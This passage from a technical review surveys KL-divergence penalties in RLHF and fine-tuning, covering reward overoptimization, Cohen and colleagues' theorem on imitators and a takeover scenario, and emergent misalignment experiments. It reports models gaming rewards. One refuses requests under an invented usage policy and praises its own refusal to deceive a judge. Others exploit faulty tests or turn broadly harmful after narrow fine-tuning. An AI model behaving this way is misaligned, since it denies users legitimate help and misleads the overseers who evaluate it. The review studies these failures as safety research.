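A KL limit that suits one method also may not suit another. Reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same proxy score. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as happens when successive updates point in the same direction. Gao and colleagues add that some changes raise the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a very small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL limit.

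Another way to delay the decline is to replace the proxy. A developer could train a new reward model at k equally spaced points along the way. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that the final gold score rises by β · d · ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

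### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, using GPT-4's choices between responses as the gold standard. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the 2022 formula. The overall pattern is therefore more certain than the exact formula.

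Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain where the square root comes from. They assume that true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the reference policy picks responses without regard to reward. A standard inequality then says that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can gain at most

K/t + t · σ²/2

for any positive number t. The bound is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ · √(2K). Quadrupling the KL budget therefore at most doubles the gain.

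The amount of preference data sets a second ceiling. In their model, a developer can tell that a response is better than average only if it appeared in a comparison. M comparisons contain at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are suitable answers to a given prompt. The best of these is unlikely to be far above average, so the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

The lower of the two ceilings applies. If p is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and KL beyond about 6.4 nats cannot raise it. Ten times as much data would raise the ceiling only to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Developers can't use this rule to calculate a specific budget, though, because p is a stylised measure of how far comparisons for one prompt help with another.

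The test of the data ceiling used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The square-root curve also fit, though less closely, when noise reversed about a third of the preference labels. The researchers did not train any policy with reinforcement learning, so the test covers only selection among the reference model's own responses.

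*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a weakness in using one model to judge another. The experiment followed the 2022 design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, training scores again rose while gold scores fell. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, both rose.

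But the model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to deceive the gold judge. It refused requests, invented a usage policy that each request supposedly broke, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. On a public creative-writing test, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, these responses beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had expected their own models to be too weak for such strategies and had warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Liu and colleagues had left out the KL penalty because it did not improve performance, so this run doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the deception.

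Other researchers are trying to keep the reward accurate without holding the model near its starting point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model changes the score a lot. They argue that such peaks are often mistakes, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly.

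Their method penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights. It did better than a KL penalty in training on human preferences and on mathematics problems, including some where another language model judged the answers. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than tokens and doesn't rule out rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region.

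Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the reference model during training led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. Resets allow more total change from the original model, so something besides closeness to it evidently helps keep the reward model accurate.

In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a preliminary finding that a KL penalty did not stop models from learning to exploit faulty tests, but did change their written reasoning.

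### When the reference imitates people

Developers usually train the reference model to imitate people they trust to behave well, by predicting what those people would write, and then keep the policy close to that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still behave very differently from the people it imitates.

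With ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third point must be near each other. This property is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence lacks it. Suppose a trusted nurse never recommends a double dose, but a model that imitates the nurse recommends one in 1,000 responses. Three divergences then matter:

- KL(nurse ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.999), or 0.001 nats. Training an imitator on human text reduces the divergence in this direction.
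- KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0, if the policy copies the imitator exactly.
- KL(policy ‖ nurse) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the nurse never does.

The policy can also perform worse than the imitator. By the single-event bound, a KL limit of 6.9 nats would allow the policy to recommend a double dose every time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator leaves a gap in unfamiliar situations. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that might be producing the actions it observes. A program L bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. The weights then shift towards the programs that predict best.

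Now suppose that an event E happens for the first time. For any level of reward below the maximum, the theorem says that some policy will exceed it from then on while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. The proof constructs this policy in five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that earn a high reward.
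2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward and the target, and it has to search for a policy that reaches the target.
3. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Since E has never happened before, both programs have made identical predictions so far. No amount of past data can have changed their relative weights.
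5. Once E happens, the imitator must give every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

The paper's statement of the theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that also holds.

If the extra code took 100 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 69 nats, no matter how many steps the agent then took. The agent could also imitate people until E happened, without using any of its KL budget before then.

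More training data hardly helps. It can only make the remaining unprecedented events take more code to describe, and some simple ones always remain. For example, reaching the trillionth step is unprecedented when it happens but takes very little code to specify. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous data sets.

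The result matters most when a very high reward is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could earn the maximum by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from intervening. This kind of goal has a very short description, such as "add up the rewards", so it adds little to Δ.

The theorem doesn't show that every practical KL limit would fail. A limit of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, which seems too few for the search program and the description of an event. Ordinary training also might not find the policy, as with the result on heavy-tailed rewards.

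A limit on total variation distance would be worse than a KL limit, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted people. Under such a limit, the policy that maximises reward raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the faulty reward. With a limit of 0.01, it could give about 1% of its probability to an action that the trusted people would never take. A finite KL divergence from a perfect copy rules that action out.

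### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The open language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's reference model. A separate network scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

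The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty at each token. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built into the network a KL budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the teacher had learned too little.

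With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. Many empty replies fit into 256 tokens, and the teacher dropped the blank lines between turns to fit more. With 10 nats, the limit was too tight for the teacher to guarantee empty replies or change the spacing, but it still used most of the allowed KL on making its replies empty, and often succeeded.

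Both teachers used most of their budgets early in the conversation. Mixtral continues patterns it finds in the text, so after a few silent turns it also expects silence, and further silence adds little KL. Suppose Mixtral gives an empty reply a probability of 1% at first, 10% after one silent turn, 50% after two and 95% from then on. A teacher that always stays silent uses

ln 100 + ln 10 + ln 2 ≈ 7.6 nats

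on its first three turns and only 0.05 nats on each later one. Thirty more silent turns bring the total to 9.1 nats. If the probability had stayed at 1%, the same 33 turns would have required 152 nats.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the model with less reward training.

| Comparison | First model judged better | First model judged more complex or unpredictable |
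|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points. An automated judge's ratings are weaker evidence than human ratings, but the problem is visible in the transcripts, where a student says "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher doesn't answer. The reward was crude, and the study reports no run without a budget, so it doesn't measure how much harm the budget prevented.

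Cohen and colleagues also argue that the teacher moved further from real human behaviour than its KL limit suggests. Under a 10-nat limit, a policy can be certain to do something only if its reference does it at least once in about 22,000 tries, and they doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student like this one even that often. If they are right, the teacher's KL divergence from the human data exceeds 10 nats even though its divergence from Mixtral does not. This is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it applies less clearly to the 10-nat teacher, which was not always silent.

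When the researchers retrained the teachers on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, the average KL per token halved, but the teachers did not behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of KL per token.

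The experiment supports the claims that an imitator allows for simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would avoid, and that reward training can find and amplify this behaviour. It doesn't confirm the part of the theory in which policies are simple because they are nearly optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to test the theorem directly.

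### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead of lowering the KL limit. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models of the trusted people. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the most plausible models and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

Suppose three plausible models of the nurse remain:

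| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Pessimistic reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Double dose | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The equally weighted average gives a double dose a 1% chance, which reward training could amplify. The pessimistic reference gives it zero probability because one plausible model predicts that the nurse would never recommend it. The pessimistic probabilities add up to only 98%, so the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 2% of the time.

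If the true model of the nurse is among those kept, the pessimistic reference never gives an action a higher probability than the nurse would. Every log-ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large as it would be with the nurse as the reference, so

KL(policy ‖ nurse) ≤ KL(policy ‖ pessimistic reference)

Keeping a policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic reference therefore guarantees that it is also within 10 nats of the nurse. A developer can make the true model as likely as desired to be among those kept, but raising that likelihood means keeping more models, which tends to make the imitator ask for help more often. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, as the copyright method of Vyas and colleagues does, would break the guarantee because it could push a probability above the nurse's.

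The requests for help become rarer. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that the cubed probability of asking at each step has a finite sum over infinitely many steps.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a starting point, but they are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also note that a policy confined to things people might do could lack some superhuman abilities and would sometimes have to wait for a person. The guarantee is strongest for actions that the trusted people never take. If the nurse occasionally gives bad advice, the policy can still give that advice more often within the KL limit.

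### A penalty that treats similar words as close

Another proposal, *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026), replaces KL divergence with a distance that accounts for how tokens relate to one another. In the paper's example, a model describes a picture of a small cat, and changing its answer from "cat" to "kitten" should count as a smaller change than changing it to "table".

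Their penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. Moving probability between tokens with similar meanings should cost little. Suppose a move from "cat" to "kitten" costs 0.2 per unit of probability and a move from "cat" to "table" costs 1:

| Model | cat | kitten | table | KL from reference | Wasserstein distance from reference |
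|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 5% | 5% | – | – |
| Prefers "kitten" | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.46 nats | 0.17 |
| Prefers "table" | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.46 nats | 0.85 |

The two altered models have the same KL divergence from the reference, but the Wasserstein distance is five times as large for the one that prefers "table".

In training, the researchers weight each move of probability between two tokens by the straight-line distance between the tokens' embeddings in the reference model. Computing the exact Wasserstein distance over a whole vocabulary at every token would take too long, so they use a smoothed approximation that keeps only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most likely tokens from each model, and combines the rest. They subtract the resulting penalty for each response token from the reward, as they would a KL penalty. The calculation adds only 2.5% to training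 time.

In the main tests, Google's Gemma 2B wrote summaries and dialogue. GPT-4 compared them with the output of the same model trained under an ordinary KL penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each alternative.

| Penalty | Summaries: preferred to KL | Dialogue: preferred to KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| KL in the opposite direction | 4.0% | 56.4% |
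| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |

Each figure comes from five rounds of 50 prompts. The advantage was smaller with other models, at 53.2% for summaries by Gemma 7B and 56.0% for dialogue by a small Qwen model. The researchers chose each penalty's strength based on its results, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of change constant.

These win rates measure response quality, so they do not show that the penalty bounded semantic drift. A model could raise its win rate by changing its answers more, if GPT-4 rated the changed answers higher.

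Other measurements suggest that the KL and Wasserstein penalties behave much alike. During training on summaries, their correlation was 0.917. When both were scaled to the same range, the slope relating the Wasserstein penalty to the KL penalty was 0.579, which indicates that the Wasserstein penalty was generally more lenient.

Na and colleagues also checked whether both penalties tracked the similarity between the trained model's responses and the reference model's, as measured automatically by BERTScore. With the penalty's sign reversed, a correlation of 1 would mean that it tracked similarity perfectly. The Wasserstein penalty had a correlation of 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty. The Wasserstein penalty correlated more strongly on both tasks, but it accounted for less than 5% of the variation in similarity.

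If "with" and "without" have similar embeddings, this penalty, like any other based on token embeddings, does little to discourage reversing the advice about the tablets. A KL limit would at least cap how likely the reversed advice could become. Na and colleagues did not test reversals of meaning. BERTScore also relies on embeddings, so even a strong correlation with it would not have shown that the penalty could detect such reversals.

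## Fine-tuning experiments with output and feature penalties

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit, but it can still change a model's behaviour far beyond what the example texts show. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question or expressing racist and sexist views. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the result came out failed to predict it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They found that 7.5% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

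Emergent misalignment is a good test of closeness constraints because researchers can measure the trained behaviour and its unwanted spread separately. Narrow misalignment is bad behaviour on the training topic, such as giving bad legal advice, and general misalignment is bad behaviour on unrelated questions. A good constraint should prevent general misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour, which stands in for any unusual behaviour that a developer might legitimately want to teach.

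### A KL penalty and a feature penalty

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several constraints on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers (insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice) and trained on about 5,400 examples from each. One constraint was a KL penalty:

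loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL between the model in training and the original model

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the example answers become more probable. The second constraint was LDIFS, Mukhoti and colleagues' feature-distance penalty, which the researchers computed from every fifth layer. For both penalties, they compared the models on the harmful training examples themselves.

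GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model, with λ at 0.1 for KL and 1.0 for LDIFS.

| Training data | General: no penalty | General: KL | General: LDIFS | Narrow: no penalty | Narrow: KL | Narrow: LDIFS |
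|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by about 91% or 92% on every dataset, and narrow misalignment by between 31% and 62%. Increased incoherence doesn't explain these reductions. With the legal data, for example, the share of incoherent answers to general questions fell from 23% to 2%.

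LDIFS did almost nothing, and raising λ from 0.01 to 1.0 made no clear difference. But LDIFS also barely changed narrow misalignment or coherence, which suggests that it was too weak to constrain training much. Kaczér and colleagues tried no value above 1.0 and did not report how far the activations moved. The λ values for the output and feature penalties can't be compared directly, because one multiplies nats and the other a squared vector length. The experiment therefore shows only that this feature penalty failed at the strengths tested. A stronger one might also fail, because equal distances in activation space can have very unequal effects on behaviour.

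KL had a similar effect on the 32B model. General misalignment fell from 4.18% to zero with the code data, and from 35–41% to 2.5–5.8% with the other three datasets. Narrow misalignment again fell substantially. The researchers did not report LDIFS results for this model.

### The cost of the KL penalty

The penalty's strength affects how much narrow learning it prevents. The next table gives the percentages of misaligned answers from the 7B model at each λ.

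| λ | Code: general | Code: narrow | Legal: general | Legal: narrow | Medical: general | Medical: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
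| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

With the code data, a λ of 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and barely reduced performance on the narrow task. No value did as well with the legal data, where the setting that removed most of the general misalignment also removed more than half of the narrow misalignment. A developer can't assume that a penalty strength chosen on one dataset will suit another.

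Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks, including an invented arithmetic in which the symbols change meaning. In the first of its three altered versions, plus and times are swapped, so "4 + 2" equals 8. The model trained without a penalty reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered versions, and LDIFS made little difference. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training. The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic, which was 48% with it and 37% without.

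One would expect a KL penalty to do badly on this sort of task. The original model gives the redefined answers a very low probability, so making them likely requires a large divergence from that model on the very examples being trained on.

The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese. The original model got none of the answers exactly right, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Perhaps this is because the answers come from the passage in the prompt, which would make them less improbable to the model before fine-tuning. In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a KL penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%, while a penalty of 1.0 left the model no better than before training.

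Most of these figures come from single runs. The legal model's general misalignment under a λ of 0.1 is 2.21% in the main results and 2.96% in the comparison of strengths, so small differences mean little. The arithmetic and Faroese tests used only the strength chosen on the harmful data, and a weaker penalty might have let the model learn the new arithmetic. The general test has only eight questions in three formats. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked these eight because the answers were interesting, and that misalignment was about 20% on them but 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The gap between KL and LDIFS is far too large for these limitations to explain, but the exact rates aren't reliable estimates of how often such a model would misbehave in use.

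Kaczér and colleagues preferred a method that uses no distance constraint. They mixed in ordinary instruction examples equal to 5% of the training data, choosing those to which already misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and leaving out refusals. General misalignment in the 7B model fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, with no loss of narrow learning. The same 5% was less effective in the 32B model, where general misalignment was still 7.9% after training on the medical data. The added examples show the model how to behave outside the narrow task, which a KL penalty on the harmful examples does not do directly.

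### Measuring KL on other topics

A KL penalty can also cover behaviour outside the narrow task, if the developer measures it there. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, used this approach to train a model that misbehaves only on one topic. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice had produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then changed the training as follows:

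1. GPT-4o turned each medical example into a parallel one on another topic, such as finance, with a question, a good answer and a bad answer.
2. Training reduced the loss on the bad medical advice as before.
3. At the same time, it reduced the KL divergence from the original model on the parallel examples, over a mixture of good and bad answers.

The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Just adding good advice on other topics worked much less well. General misalignment still emerged when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and when it was diluted enough to remove the misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

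So the model can learn a narrow solution. But when the researchers removed the KL term and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again, which means the penalty had been keeping it at a solution that ordinary training moves away from.

To find out why, they compared the efficiency and stability of the narrow and general solutions. They measured efficiency by how low the training loss could go for a given size of weight change, rescaling each set of learned changes to a range of sizes and recording the loss at each. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the learned changes. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.

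If the general solution fits the bad medical advice with a smaller change to the weights, a penalty on weight distance would tend to favour the broadly misaligned model. In KL divergence, however, the general solution was about twice as far from the original model as the narrow one, on both medical and general questions. That may be why Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty reduced general misalignment more than narrow misalignment, even though it measured KL only on the harmful examples.

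Soligo and colleagues also found that some models trained with a weaker KL penalty passed the behavioural test, giving no misaligned answers to general questions, until the researchers scaled up the learned weight changes and emergent misalignment appeared. These models had evidently learned the general solution, and the penalty had only kept its effect too small to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not have this problem.

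In 2025, a separate team compared seven methods, again fine-tuning on bad medical advice but with Qwen3-8B. The methods had only about 300 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour to work with. They included adding the examples to the training data, giving them extra weight, removing the part of each update that conflicted with them, and penalising changes in hidden representations on them. A plain KL penalty on the examples gave the best trade-off between learning the narrow task and preserving general alignment.

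In this second comparison between KL and a feature penalty, with both measured on examples of good behaviour, KL again did better. The comparison with simply adding the examples to the training data is harder to interpret, because they came from a collection of human preferences rather than from the model itself, and some of the preferred answers were only better than a worse alternative. Training on such answers also teaches the model their faults, while a KL penalty only penalises the model for changing its predictions on them.

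### Which examples the penalty should cover

All three groups found that a KL penalty reduces emergent misalignment, but they applied it to different data. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the examples the model was supposed to learn, so it directly opposed learning the task. Soligo and colleagues applied it to matching examples from other topics, which left the model free to change its medical answers. The seven-method comparison used a small general sample of good behaviour and still found a trade-off between task performance and alignment. The experiments used different models and tests, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, only Soligo and colleagues' model fully learned the narrow task without becoming generally misaligned, and only their KL examples were designed to show where the narrow behaviour should not apply.

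We would expect this from the proofs about KL, because a limit on average divergence guarantees nothing about prompts outside the measured set. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty improved answers to general questions because of how the model happened to generalise. A developer who knows which behaviour must stay the same has good reason to measure KL on that behaviour.

Few developers could cover everything a user might ask, so it would help to know which prompts are most at risk. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's activations predict this fairly well before any fine-tuning. They averaged the activations for the harmful training prompts and used cosine similarity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation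 between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The prediction for any single prompt would be weaker. The result still suggests favouring prompts just outside the intended topic, but close to it in the original model's activations, when choosing KL examples. None of these experiments tried that.

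The seven-method team found something similar in a second experiment. They trained Google's Gemma 2B on questions about greatest common divisors in which every answer the user proposed was correct. The model learned to agree and began to confirm wrong answers as well. Adding examples of corrected mistakes about divisors protected against this, but adding examples about capital cities did not.

The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once. Part of a penalty's success on one dataset may therefore come from the format or length of the examples.

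### Penalties on selected features

LDIFS penalises movement in every direction of the activation space. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised movement along only 20 directions, which they chose for their effect on behaviour. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of separate features. They found the 20 features in three steps:

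1. They compared the original model with a misaligned copy and listed the features whose average activity had changed most.
2. They kept a feature only if pushing it one way made the original model misbehave and pushing it the other way made the misaligned copy behave better.
3. They ranked the survivors by how much they could change behaviour without making the text incoherent.

During fine-tuning, the penalty applied only when one of these features moved past its value in the original model in the harmful direction. Averaged over six topics, this cut general misalignment by 93%, but it also raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by 4% in relative terms. A KL penalty gave a worse trade-off in the same tests. Penalising randomly chosen features did not help, so the benefit came from choosing the right features, not from restraining activations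 in general.

This helps explain why LDIFS fails. Both methods keep activations near those of the original model, as measured on the fine-tuning examples. A total distance includes thousands of irrelevant changes along with the few that matter, so those few can grow without increasing the total much.

However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The 20 features were still under control, but the model had come to rely on others. They repeated the search on this model and found new features with a similar effect. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower but did not eliminate it. A penalty on known features bounds only those features, so continued training can still produce misalignment through others.

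The features may not carry over to every kind of data either. Features found with financial advice also worked for the other topics that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested. But when Li and colleagues extracted a single misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code, it had almost no similarity to the direction from the same model trained on bad medical advice (average cosine −0.04). Removing the code direction from the medical model made its answers worse.

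A penalty on outputs can be just as selective. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model instructed to be malicious wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. The researchers built a set of test answers whose probabilities together indicate how far the student has moved towards the teacher's trait, and penalised the student only when that one measure left a narrow range.

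The misaligned rate fell to 6.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. Matching that rate with a KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The method works only for traits that a developer already knows to look for, and the results varied considerably between runs. Together with *BLOCK-EM*, though, these results suggest that targeting the right change matters more than whether the penalty acts on activations or outputs.

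### Stopping early

A developer might not need a penalty if the model learns the task before the misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that it usually does. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. They saved copies during training and tested them on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the writer would do after a betrayal. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

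Only two of the 12 models met that standard in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all models, seven runs showed the effect. In five of them (71%), the researchers could pick a saved copy of the model that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment then declined sharply. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service does not provide saved copies, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

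The result is encouraging for insecure code, but "safe" means only that a test on 720 completions found no significant difference. The researchers also searched backwards from the end of training for the latest copy that passed, which favours copies that passed by luck. The early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B passed, but it still behaved much like the fully trained one under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. This resembles the hidden general solution in Soligo and colleagues' weakly penalised models.

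Early stopping did much worse with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the 240 sentences, on average after 39% of the task learning, and no copy was both safe and at least 90% trained. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between medical harm and the questions about harm in their test. But models often stayed truthful for longer, so stopping early could still prevent some of the spread.

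Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give further reason for doubt. In most of their experiments, general misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules when fine-tuning on risky financial advice, but none learned the task equally well with meaningfully less misalignment.

Early stopping and a KL penalty can look alike, since both keep the model closer to where it began. In Gao and colleagues' reward training, the penalty did little more than stop training sooner, but the medical experiments suggest that a KL penalty on other topics can do more. Stopping early forced a trade-off between learning the bad advice and avoiding its spread, while Soligo and colleagues' model learned the advice fully and answered every general question acceptably. The two groups used different models and tests, and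 nobody has yet compared the methods at equal levels of narrow learning. For insecure code, where the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, early stopping is the simpler option, provided the developer tests the saved copies on more than the task itself.

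## Measured KL divergence and lost abilities

Some researchers train a model without limiting how far it can move from its starting point, then measure how far it moved and check whether its behaviour changed correspondingly. Most of these studies concern catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use) and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can in simulation. After training with dozens of settings, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost intact, even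 without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting.

KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted much of this forgetting. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers used KL(old ‖ new), the opposite direction to the usual RLHF penalty. This direction is more sensitive to abandoned behaviour than to new behaviour.

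Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test. They trained a three-layer network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A digit's label counted as correct if both were even or both were odd, so any even digit was a correct label for a 4. Each digit therefore had several correct labels, much as a language model can word a good answer in many ways.

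The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in this test, again with a quadratic curve.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) | 96% |
| KL(new ‖ old), as in RLHF | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
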